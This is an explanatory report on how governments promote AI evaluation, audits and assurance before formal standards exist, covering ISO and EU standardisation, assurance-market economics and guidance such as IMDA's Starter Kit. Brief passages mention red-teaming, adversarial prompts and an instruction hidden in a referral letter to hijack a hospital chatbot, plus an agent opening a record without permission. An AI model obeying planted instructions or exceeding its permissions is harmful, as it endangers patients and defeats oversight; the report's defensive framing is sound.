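# How governments promote AI safety methods and independent assurance before formal standards exist

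## What AI assurance is and what a formal standard would add

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The word "assurance" came from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management before anyone applied it to AI, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Much of the evidence comes from safety methods, which are techniques that make an AI system safer or show how safe it is. Examples include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, and monitoring a system while people use it.

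In most industries, assessors check products against formal standards, which are technical documents that recognised standards bodies adopt by consensus. AI has few such standards and new ones take years to write, but hospitals, banks and government offices already use AI systems. Governments have therefore begun to promote safety methods and independent checks without waiting for them. They publish guidance, fund research and shared test facilities, test models themselves, and create demand for audits.

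A few public bodies do much of this work. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) makes policy on AI assurance, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, researches and tests advanced AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement science agency, contributes to standards and publishes voluntary frameworks. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is NIST's contact point with AI developers on testing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the country's digital industry, including tools for testing AI. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes EU laws and asks European standards bodies to write supporting standards.

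### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to summarise patient notes. The company that built it is the developer, and the hospital, which uses it on the wards, is the deployer. A bad summary might leave out a penicillin allergy or give the patient a relative's diagnosis.

An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does, or can be made to do. The hospital could run the chatbot on several hundred old sets of notes and ask doctors to count its omissions and inventions. The results would describe the chatbot's behaviour, but someone would still have to judge whether that behaviour is good enough for a ward.

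An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. An auditor at the hospital might use the error counts, but would also ask who approved the purchase, how nurses report a faulty summary, and whether the developer keeps patient data. People in the field use the word loosely. RTAU's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), from a British government unit on responsible technology, distinguished compliance audits, which descend from the checking of financial accounts, from bias audits, in which a tester submits inputs to a system and observes the outputs. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) used the term more broadly, to include inspections by regulators and studies of a system's effects on society. A hospital that asks for "an audit" could receive any of these, so it needs to name the criteria.

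Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process, person or management system meets stated requirements. Certificates for the chatbot, for the way the developer runs its business and for the individual auditor support quite different conclusions about the safety of a summary.

A national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), accredits an organisation by confirming that it is competent and impartial enough to test, inspect or certify. UKAS would assess the firm that certifies the chatbot, not the chatbot itself. According to the British guidance, UKAS cannot accredit firms that sell "assurance as a service", because of a conflict of interest.

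The developer, the hospital or a third party could do this checking. The developer knows the training data and the model's inner workings, and can fix the problems it finds, but it also wants to sell the product. The hospital knows its own patients and its doctors' abbreviations, and can notice failures that never appear in the developer's tests, but it rarely has the skills or access to look inside the model. A third-party assurance provider is independent of both but relies on them for information. RTAU (2021) recommended that the developer run its own red-teaming and impact assessments, and that an outside body then test that work. The prospect of an outside check may also push developers to do better work internally. Public opinion is another reason to use outsiders, because who does the assuring matters as much to the public as the process, according to the UK government's *Trusted third-party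 AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

### How standards bodies make a formal standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. It writes AI standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through a shared subcommittee for AI. ISO sets out six stages:

1. Proposal. Members of the relevant committee vote for three months on whether to start. A simple majority of the participating members must agree, and at least five must nominate experts.
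2. Preparation. A working group of experts, who act independently of their governments and national bodies, writes successive drafts until the group agrees.
3. Committee. National members comment and vote on the draft, again in as many rounds as consensus requires.
4. Enquiry. All ISO members receive the draft for three months of comment and voting. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
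5. Approval. Members cast a final yes or no vote within two months, under the same thresholds.
6. Publication.

The double threshold at the enquiry and approval stages protects countries outside the committee. If the committee has 30 participating members and 60 countries vote in all, the draft needs 20 of the 30 to vote in favour, but 16 negative votes from any of the 60 countries will still defeat it.

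Developing a standard usually takes about three years, according to an ISO and IEC estimate cited in *Role of Standards* (2024) by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A chart in *Opplæringstrinn II*, training material from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge, allows 24 months to reach the enquiry draft and up to 36 months to publication. The proposal, enquiry and approval votes account for only about eight of those months. Drafting and persuasion fill most of the rest, and they take time even when the subject is uncontroversial. ISO/TC 154's *Adoption of a revision of ISO 34000 with no scope expansion* (September 2025) set a 36-month schedule for revising a vocabulary for dates and times, with publication in October 2028. Standards bodies generally review a standard at least once every five years after publication, though the AI Standards Hub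 expects AI standards to need more frequent updates (*Standards at a glance*).

The European route, which produces harmonised standards, adds a step before and after the drafting. The Commission first asks one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, to write the standard. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

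The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act, which covers quality management systems, took roughly three years from request to application. The Commission made its original request in 2023. The enquiry on the draft is dated 30 October 2025 (CEN, *prEN 18286*), and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026 (CEN, *EN 18286*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*).

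CEN and CENELEC had tried to speed up their AI standards. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains an exceptional measure that lets AI drafts skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. Skipping the vote saves a committee some months, but comments from the enquiry wait for the next version, so the committee publishes the text before correcting its known faults.

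### What a standard supplies

A hospital that carefully tests a chatbot on its own notes has real evidence about how the chatbot performs on those notes, even without a formal standard. The claim in the British guidance that "without standards we have advice, not assurance" is therefore a little too strong. But without a standard, the hospital has no way to use anyone else's evidence.

A formal standard would first add agreed criteria. Two developers may both advertise 98% accuracy when one counts a missing allergy as an error and the other counts only false statements. With a common definition and test method, a hospital could compare the two figures. Audits have the same problem. In comments to NTIA, the accounting firm PwC pointed out that without generally accepted standards, people can't tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did or how qualified the auditor was.

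Accreditation also depends on standards, both for the certifier and for what it certifies. The standards for certifiers and testers are mature. ISO/IEC 17025, for instance, covers testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products. But there are too few AI-specific requirements for an accredited laboratory or certifier to apply. The UK roadmap gives this shortage as the reason accreditation will do little for quality in the near term.

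Finally, legislators can cite a standard instead of writing technical detail into law. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* applies this "presumption of conformity" to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as systems for hiring or law enforcement. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it complies with the law.

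A law that relies on standards can be delayed when the standards are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, and lawmakers gave late standards as one reason. The delay in standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

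Even a finished standard may settle less than a buyer hopes. NTIA distinguishes requirements, which use "shall", from guidelines, which use "should" or "may" and give an auditor little to enforce. Many AI standards also describe how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Deciding how much worse the chatbot may perform on the notes of patients who speak little English requires a value judgment, and NTIA found standards bodies hesitant to make such judgments alone.

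Access is another complaint. NTIA calculated that reading the standards its commenters cited would cost more than $1,700. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed for more openness in the drafting of European AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The AI standards that exist at the end of 2026

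The main published documents cover vocabulary, management and bias measurement. "TR" and "TS" stand for technical report and technical specification, which have less authority than a full international standard.

| Document | Subject | Use to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | Common terms for the contract |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risk | A model for the developer's risk work, mostly in "should" statements |
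| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system | Evidence that the developer governs its AI work in an orderly way |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems | Grounds for trusting the certifier |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 and TS 12791 | Bias in AI systems | Methods for checking whether some patients fare worse |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers under the AI Act | Evidence that the developer controls and documents its development process |

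Other standards documents cover the robustness of neural networks and the cyber security of AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework often appears beside these standards, but it is a voluntary government framework that did not go through a standards body.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard that buyers are most likely to meet on a supplier's website, and the easiest to misread. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines by which an organisation runs its work. A certifier checks whether the developer has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and corrects faults. It does not run the chatbot on patient notes and count the missing allergies. Two developers with the same certificate could sell products with very different error rates. (UKAS has been piloting accreditation for the certifiers, which vouches for their competence and leaves the object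 of the certificate unchanged.)

There is still a good argument for standards of this kind. A test result applies to one version of a model, and developers change their models often. An organisation with sound routines will test again after each change, so the hospital would want the management system as well as the product test.

EN 18286 is also a management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it to Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to operate a quality management system. Related standards on risk management, cyber security and logging are still to come.

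### What is missing for frontier models and AI agents

NTIA judged in 2024 that the lack of standards might hinder evaluation most for foundation models. This broad class includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) reported that standards bodies had concentrated on terminology for AI in general and had begun to move on to management and process, while measurement, testing and performance needed more work. By then, NIST had listed shared testing practices and incident response plans as urgent and ready for standardisation, but considered methods for interpreting a model's inner workings too immature. According to the UK roadmap, it was still unclear in September 2025 what standards AI systems and the firms that assure them should meet.

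To report whether a frontier model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, an evaluator needs an agreed set of tasks and an agreed minimum effort to draw out the model's abilities, since too little effort produces a falsely reassuring result. Someone must also decide what level of success counts as dangerous and how long the finding holds once the developer updates the model. None of the documents in the table above settles these points.

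For now, the EU relies on a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission has endorsed but which is not a formal standard. Parts of the code are hard to audit against as written. One measure requires developers to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, needed a full legal analysis to work out what the measure requires, and turned the result into a checklist.

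AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, are also difficult to test. If the hospital's supplier upgraded the chatbot so that it could order scans and edit patient records, tests of its summaries would cover only a small part of what could go wrong. A useful test has to include the tools, the permissions and the hospital's settings, because a model that is harmless with read-only access can be dangerous when it can edit records. The hospital and the supplier would also need to agree which actions require a doctor's approval, what the agent must log, and how to score a run in which it orders the right scan using a record it had no permission to open. The published standards in the table give them no common method for making these decisions.

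## Why governments act before standards are agreed, and the case for waiting

Leaving these gaps to the standards committees costs a government little and avoids the embarrassment of promoting a test that later proves useless. But when NTIA invited comments on how to hold AI developers to account, many respondents wanted the US federal government to do more. According to *Increase Federal Government Role* (2024), a chapter of NTIA's subsequent report, they asked for money for safety research, auditor training and shared test datasets. Some wanted mandatory audits, with federal certification of the auditors. Commenters also agreed that formal standards were vital, and several warned about audits carried out before those standards exist.

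### Buyers cannot judge the quality of assurance

The economist George Akerlof, in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), used the example of cars to show how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't recognise them. (A lemon is a car with hidden faults.) Good firms that check AI systems could disappear for the same reason.

Suppose half of these firms do rigorous work and half do superficial work. A rigorous check costs 70 to supply and is worth 100 to the buyer, while a superficial one costs 10 and is worth 20. Buyers who can't tell them apart have an even chance of getting either, so they will pay at most 60. The rigorous firms can't cover their costs at that price and leave. Buyers soon realise that only superficial firms remain, and the price falls to 20 or less. Nobody supplies rigorous checks any more, even though each one would have created 30 of value.

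The result depends on the share of firms that are rigorous. If it were more than five-eighths, the average check would be worth more than 70 and the rigorous firms could stay. So anyone who uses this argument to justify government action needs some idea of how common poor assurance is.

A quality mark could bring the rigorous firms back, if buyers believe it:

| | Rigorous firm | Superficial firm |
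|---|---|---|
| Profit per check at a price of 60 | −10 | 50 |
| Profit without the mark, once buyers expect the worst | 0 (it leaves) | 10 |
| Profit with the mark, before paying for it | 30 | 90 |
| Most it would pay for the mark | 30 | 80 |

The mark restores the market only if it costs a rigorous firm less than 30 and would cost a superficial one more than 80 to obtain. A flat fee can't achieve this. At a fee of 20 both kinds of firm would buy the mark, and at 50 only the superficial firms would want it. Whoever awards the mark has to examine the work, perhaps by repeating a sample of each firm's tests. A superficial firm might then decide to spend the extra 60 and do the job properly, which would suit buyers very well. (Several ways of marking quality are on offer, with different weaknesses.)

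Some evidence suggests that AI assurance has this problem. BSA, a software trade association, told NTIA that the quality of audits would vary significantly without common standards. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) cites a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or used problematic metrics. The share of harmful tools may be lower, since this figure counts tools that only mention such metrics.

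However, the market hasn't collapsed. DSIT counted 84 specialised AI assurance companies in the UK, compared with 17 in a government study a year earlier. We can't tell from a count of companies which of them are rigorous, so the rigorous ones may still be leaving, as we would expect from Akerlof's argument.

Real buyers also behave less predictably than those in the example. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked participants to make decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems. The researchers varied the share of bad systems and how much participants could see about each one. With no information, people delegated too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not its data quality,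 improved their choices enough to offset twice as many bad systems. The benefit shrank when most systems were bad. The experiment supports the claim that buyers need information, but it doesn't test whether good suppliers leave, because the researchers fixed the mix of systems.

Even a real lemons problem doesn't justify every remedy. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a minimum quality standard may or may not benefit society in such a market, and concluded that the lemons argument alone isn't a sufficient reason for licensing. In the example above, a ban on superficial checks would deprive buyers of something worth 20 that costs only 10. A shop whose chatbot recommends recipes may need only a superficial check. Marks and published scores can also have side effects. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which public report cards led healthcare providers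 to select their patients by risk, although restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchens.

### Firms underfund test methods that everyone can use

Good tests are expensive to design. To find out reliably whether a hospital chatbot leaves allergies out of its summaries, someone has to collect patient records, pay doctors to mark them and discard the versions of the test that don't work. Once the method is public, other firms can use it for free. Suppose the work costs £2 million and would save each of 20 firms £200,000. Together they would save £4 million, but no single firm will spend £2 million to save £200,000.

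Economists call the benefit to the other firms a positive externality. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, a study DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics, lists it as one of four barriers to growth, along with information asymmetries, uncertainty about the AI market and a failure to coordinate.

Public bodies have paid for such tests before. NIST has measured the accuracy of privately developed face recognition software since 2002 and published the results. NTIA credits this work with revealing that the accuracy of many algorithms differed by race or gender. A vendor testing only its own product could not have shown how widespread the problem was, and would have had little reason to publish what it found.

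The argument is weaker for the largest AI developers, which have their own reasons to pay for safety research. Wallin and Reddie observed in *Time to Act* (2023) that these companies readily publish safety research but guard the details of their models and training data. But the companies choose what to study, and they may not be interested in a hospital's allergy problem.

The case for acting early also doesn't show which methods a government should fund, so early action could entrench poor ones. If officials back a weak test, firms will train staff and build software around it, and will then have a reason to keep it. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting several rival methods and publishing how each performs, but each method then gets less money.

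### Suppliers and customers wait for each other

An assurance firm can hire specialists only if it expects enough customers to cover their salaries. Customers hesitate to buy from firms with no track record. Legislators can hardly require thousands of audits when few people are able to do them. GovAI, a research organisation, told NTIA that only a few people and organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models. If each group waits for the others, the market stays small even though all of them would prefer a larger one.

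According to *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a start-up supplying assurance doesn't know what future rules will require or which products AI companies will want, and it has to pay for research while demand is still weak. The paper proposed prizes and other payments that depend on results, to attract private money before ordinary customers arrive. Insurers could also create demand by insisting on a check before covering an AI system, but Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* concluded that they need a more developed assurance sector before they can do this fully.

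Low demand may mean that customers looked at the available checks and decided they weren't worth the money, rather than that the market is stuck. Partnership on AI's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reported that 52% of attendees at a workshop named low demand as one of the biggest gaps, but these people had chosen to attend an event about assurance.

A third explanation is that many potential customers don't know what they could buy. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 35% were familiar with red-teaming, compared with 98% for risk assessments, and 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. If ignorance is the main obstacle, guidance, which costs less than subsidies, may also do more good.

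A legal requirement would create demand immediately. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways compare it to national emissions standards, which led companies to invest heavily in climate technology. But a sudden requirement could also fill the market with superficial firms, because customers who want only to satisfy the law will choose the cheapest check that qualifies. The two researchers suggest a three-year timetable for mandatory standards, limited to significant risks, which would assure suppliers of future customers and give them time to prepare.

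### Standards need practice to draw on

A standards committee can't agree on a good test until people have tried some. Experts learn which methods work by using them on real systems and comparing results. If developers and assurance firms all wait for a standard before doing this, the committee will have very little experience to draw on.

NTIA accepted a version of this argument. It doubted that traditional standards bodies would produce assurance standards quickly, openly and comprehensively enough on their own, and suggested that governments could sometimes develop guidelines to inform later standards. Industry experts, regulators and assurance firms can then debate guidelines that people have already used.

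Acting early can make a trial look like a settled answer. Suppose researchers still disagree about which of a chatbot's omissions count as errors. If a public body certifies firms that use one method of counting, hospitals will reasonably assume that experts agree on that method. The UK government considered certifying assurance processes but decided the market wasn't ready. It feared that certificates would imply a consensus that didn't exist and make it harder for firms to change their services as practice improved.

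This is a good reason to delay certification, but a weaker one for delaying trials. A public body can publish a method with its known faults, a version number and a review date, and say that experts disagree. It also has to avoid issuing too many such documents. NTIA worried that competing standards might emerge by accident and let companies pick whichever suited them. In the British survey, 43% of firms already felt they had a limited understanding of both the UK's regulatory approach and those of other countries.

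Early practice may also favour incumbents, because large developers have the most practice to offer. They know their models best and can spare staff for government working groups. A method that assumes a large internal test team would suit them and burden a start-up. Cyber security certification shows how this can happen. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

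Waiting for formal standards would not remove this advantage, because industry dominates the standards bodies too. NTIA listed that dominance as one of three caveats about relying on conventional standards. A government that runs its own trials can at least pay smaller firms and patient groups to take part.

### Harm may come before the standard

In March 2022 an Indian missile landed in Pakistan. India described it as an accident, and nobody died, but some feared that Pakistan might retaliate. Wallin and Reddie use the case to argue that governments should agree on ways to test military AI before an automated system causes something worse. The general argument for acting early is that people already use AI systems, a standard takes about three years, and some of the harm done in the meantime can't be reversed.

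Starting early works only if the early checks catch the faults that matter. Wallin and Reddie would also run much of the effort through existing international standards bodies, so their article is a stronger argument for starting early than for bypassing those bodies.

Governments can learn about a technology by waiting, but David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem with this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, it is easy to change course, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to say which changes are needed. By the time the consequences are clear, businesses and public services have built their operations around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

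A hospital buying a chatbot could face a small version of this problem. Before the purchase, it can easily insist on a log of every source behind a summary, but it doesn't yet know whether anyone will need one. If a patient is harmed three years later, the need will be clear. By then, the supplier may have to rebuild the product to add the log, and ward staff may have forgotten how to manage without the chatbot.

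Both supporters and opponents of early action can appeal to the dilemma. Collingridge himself advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and finding out quickly when they are wrong. This advice favours pilots, guidance and research grants, which a government can withdraw within months, and counts against giving an untried test legal force.

Even a scheme that can be corrected later can do harm in the meantime if it gives people false confidence. Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 summaries, 100 of them with a serious error. Doctors read every summary and catch 80% of the errors, so 20 reach patients. An outside firm then checks the chatbot, the developer makes fixes that halve the number of serious errors, and the reassured hospital tells doctors to read only one summary in five. Of the 50 remaining errors, the doctors see about 10 and catch 8, so 42 reach patients, more than twice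 as many as before. With doctors reading one summary in five, the fixes would have to remove more than three-quarters of the original errors for fewer to reach patients than before the check.

Several commenters told NTIA they feared something similar. Open MIC, which works with investors, said companies could use AI assessments to "social wash", or appear responsible without much effort. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, warned that without measurable standards, impact assessments could provide only an appearance of accountability. DSIT's focus groups suggest that the public would be easy to reassure. Participants didn't always want to understand assurance in depth and looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands, word of mouth and kitemarks.

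But formal standards don't prevent false comfort either. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accountants had detailed standards long before Enron collapsed. The problem was that Andersen depended on Enron's money, and an AI auditor could depend on its client in the same way with or without a standard. For the hospital, the sensible precaution is to keep doctors reading the summaries until its own error counts justify reading fewer.

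### Trust, adoption and the British growth forecast

British ministers have added an economic argument. Some companies and public services hold back from AI because they don't trust it. Independent checks would give them grounds for trust, so they would adopt more AI and productivity would rise. Assurance would also become an industry in its own right, as cyber security did.

The link between checks and adoption is the least certain part. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants who could see everything relevant about each AI system avoided the bad ones, but delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. This cost them around 20% compared with delegating everything. Revealing only the accuracy scores didn't make people delegate more often either.

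Limited assurance has not stopped AI from growing either. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study 2024* found that the number of AI companies in the country rose by 85% in two years, to more than 5,800. Trust may matter more in some sectors. DSIT found that demand for assurance was most developed in sectors such as financial services and pharmaceuticals, where firms are sensitive to risk and already used to checks.

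DSIT's figures for the assurance industry itself come from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus what they buy from other firms). They were 84 specialised companies, 182 diversified firms, 225 AI developers and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The last two groups make up almost half the total. The specialised companies account for £0.36 billion of the value. Frontier Economics probably did the work under a £159,725 contract that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, which would make the data nearly three years old.

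The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives a figure of 524 firms in its foreword and, a few paragraphs later, an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", without explaining the difference. The larger figure most likely covers any firm supplying assurance in the UK, including foreign companies and those that do it as a sideline, while the smaller one covers firms based in the country that mainly do assurance. The four published categories can't confirm this, because no combination of them adds up to 161.

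Frontier Economics forecast a market of £6.53 billion in 2035, assuming that it would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years even if many of the barriers remained. The roadmap raised this to over £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", but did not show the calculation. The first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year from 2024, and the second about 30%. Nearly two-thirds of the larger figure depends on the barriers to adoption being addressed.

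Ministers were inconsistent about whether the larger figure, £18.8 billion, was a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap put the market at "over" that amount, but the statement to Parliament on the same day, DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), said "as much as". In June 2026 the industry association techUK was still using the figure, rounded up to nearly £19 billion, in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

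The whole UK AI sector produced £11.8 billion of gross value added in 2024, and assurance was equivalent to about 9% of that. If the ratio stayed the same, an assurance market of £18.8 billion would require an AI sector of roughly £220 billion, nearly 19 times its 2024 size. An earlier independent report published by the UK government compared AI assurance to cyber security, which contributed nearly £4 billion in 2019. An £18.8 billion assurance market would be almost five times that size.

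Such growth isn't impossible, but the forecast is weak support for early action. Its condition concerns barriers to AI adoption in general, and better assurance would remove only some of them. The size of the industry is also a poor measure of its benefit. When a hospital pays for a check, the payment is income to the assurance firm but a cost to the hospital, and a market full of superficial checks could also grow. The forecast doesn't measure the benefits of assurance, which are the errors that checks prevent and the useful systems that people adopt because of those checks.

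### Voluntary schemes as a substitute for law

A government that has launched a fund, a toolkit and a consortium can claim to be acting on AI and may feel less pressure to legislate, which companies may prefer. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told NTIA that NIST's voluntary framework did not create adequate incentives for accountability. PwC, which sells audits, said real accountability is harder to achieve without laws requiring companies to follow specified standards, report and undergo audits. NTIA concluded that separate legal requirements are needed to set norms and enforce them.

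The British record gives this worry some support. In November 2024 DSIT repeated that the government intended to introduce binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI. The September 2025 roadmap offered assurance firms a consortium, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund, all voluntary. The roadmap had a narrower purpose than a general AI law, so this doesn't show that the voluntary measures replaced the planned requirements.

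Voluntary work can also make a later law more practical. Legislators who want to require audits need to know what an audit costs, what access the auditor needs and how many competent firms exist, and they can learn this from pilots. They are more likely to use what they learn if the government commits in advance to a timetable, such as the three-year one that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways proposed. A published date for mandatory standards would make it harder for ministers to let a pilot run indefinitely in place of a law.

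## Voluntary guidance on how to test and assure AI systems

Guidance is the easiest voluntary measure for a government to start, because officials can publish it without passing a law or winning a vote in a standards committee. Companies usually face no penalty for ignoring guidance, so it has an effect only if they find it useful or if a customer, insurer or regulator asks them to follow it.

### How officials write guidance before experts agree

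Officials usually begin by surveying what companies and researchers already do. They publish a draft, invite comments, issue a first version and revise it as practice changes. Unlike members of an ISO committee, commenters have no vote, so officials can settle disagreements themselves and publish sooner. But readers can't tell from the finished document how many experts agree with it.

The consultation process can take a few months or more than a year. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), an April draft of guidance on generative AI, requested comments on points as basic as the glossary. The agency published the final text in July. Singapore's IMDA held a four-week consultation on a test manual, the Starter Kit, that closed on 25 June 2025, according to *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* from EDB, the country's economic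 development agency. Version 1.0 came out the following January. DSIT consulted on a self-assessment tool from November 2024 to January 2025, and the government's response is dated 6 February 2026.

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, British officials asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and a few days before the summit they issued a guide to what such policies might contain. Their guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), listed nine kinds of practice, including red-teaming, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated material. The most demanding was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what level of risk would trigger which safeguards, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Officials wanted these thresholds to be specific enough that observers with the same information would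 agree on whether a model had crossed one. They also conceded that nobody could yet write tests that reliably detect every risk.

That document is now mainly of historical interest. Officials called it a snapshot and warned that some of its measures might prove infeasible or undesirable. Its central idea was included in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies promised at the May 2024 Seoul summit to set their own risk thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now covers many of the same topics.

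### A catalogue, a framework, a self-assessment and a test manual

| Form | Example | How it could help the hospital | What the hospital must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of techniques | DSIT's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques | Find a method and a firm that has used it | Whether the method works |
| Risk framework | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Organise its work on AI risks | Which tests to run |
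| Self-assessment | DSIT's AI Management Essentials | Find gaps in its own management | Whether its answers are accurate |
| Test manual | IMDA's Starter Kit | Design, run and score a test | What score is good enough |

DSIT launched the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques in June 2023, according to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *From principles to practice* (2023). The unit, then called the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), had found that a lack of knowledge and skills was holding back the use of assurance techniques (Scott, *Introducing CDEI’s Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques to the AI Standards Hub*). Outside organisations submit case studies to the Portfolio, which readers can search by sector or by the principles in the government's AI white paper. A hospital could use it to find a way of checking chatbots for bias and a firm that sells the service. But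 DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* carries a notice that the government doesn't endorse the techniques or the organisations.

NIST's framework, first published in January 2023, divides work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the hospital, "govern" would include naming the person responsible for the chatbot, and "map" would include working out who relies on its summaries. Staff would count errors under "measure" and decide under "manage" whether to fix, restrict or switch off the chatbot. NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or use. The April 2024 draft became the profile for generative AI. The four functions are general enough for both a bank and a hospital to use, but they don't specify which cases to test.

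AI Management Essentials (AIME) is for organisations that find existing frameworks too much work, particularly small and medium-sized ones. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool Self Assessment* draws principles from existing regulations, standards and frameworks into a questionnaire. DSIT planned to add a rating for each section and a list of recommended actions, but consulted only on the questions. The law firm Burges Salmon pointed out in *UK AI Management Essentials tool published and public consultation open* that AIME examines how an organisation manages AI and doesn't evaluate its products. The University of Southampton's *Responsible AI UK Response to the AIME Tool Consultation* says that Responsible AI UK, a research network, broadly supported the tool but wanted more precision and clearer terms.

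The rating would depend on the organisation's own answers. A manager may answer that reporting works well without knowing that nurses have no way to report bad summaries. DSIT has raised the possibility of using AIME in public procurement. Suppliers would then have a reason to overrate themselves, and buyers would need to ask for evidence.

### Choosing risks and tests with the Starter Kit

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is the most practically detailed of the four. It covers applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and draws on a pilot in which companies tested real products. Users of the kit test the whole application, including its instructions, filters and source documents, because a sound model can still give bad answers in a badly built product.

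Version 1.0 covers five risks:

- hallucination and inaccuracy, when the application invents or misstates facts
- bias in decision making, when its recommendations are systematically unfair to some groups
- undesirable content, such as hate speech or help with a crime
- data leakage, when it reveals sensitive information
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override its safeguards

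IMDA uses a medical chatbot to explain how to choose which risks to test for. If the chatbot summarises medical histories, the main risk is inaccuracy. If it also advises on how urgently patients need care, bias matters too, because the chatbot may recommend less care for some groups. IMDA suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts could matter less in an application that only staff use, though it still recommends a small test for each. A hospital should be careful with this advice, because even a chatbot that only staff use may read referral letters from outside, and someone could hide an instruction to the model in one of them.

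IMDA also asks organisations to consider how severe and how likely each harm would be. Human review makes harm less likely, but it helps less when the application produces more text than people can check properly.

The hospital can then choose between two main methods. A benchmark gives the application a fixed set of inputs and scores the outputs, which works well for faults that testers can foresee. In red-teaming, testers can change their approach after each reply, so they can look for faults they did not expect and test long conversations. Doctors, security specialists and ordinary users will find different faults, so IMDA recommends choosing testers to fit the purpose.

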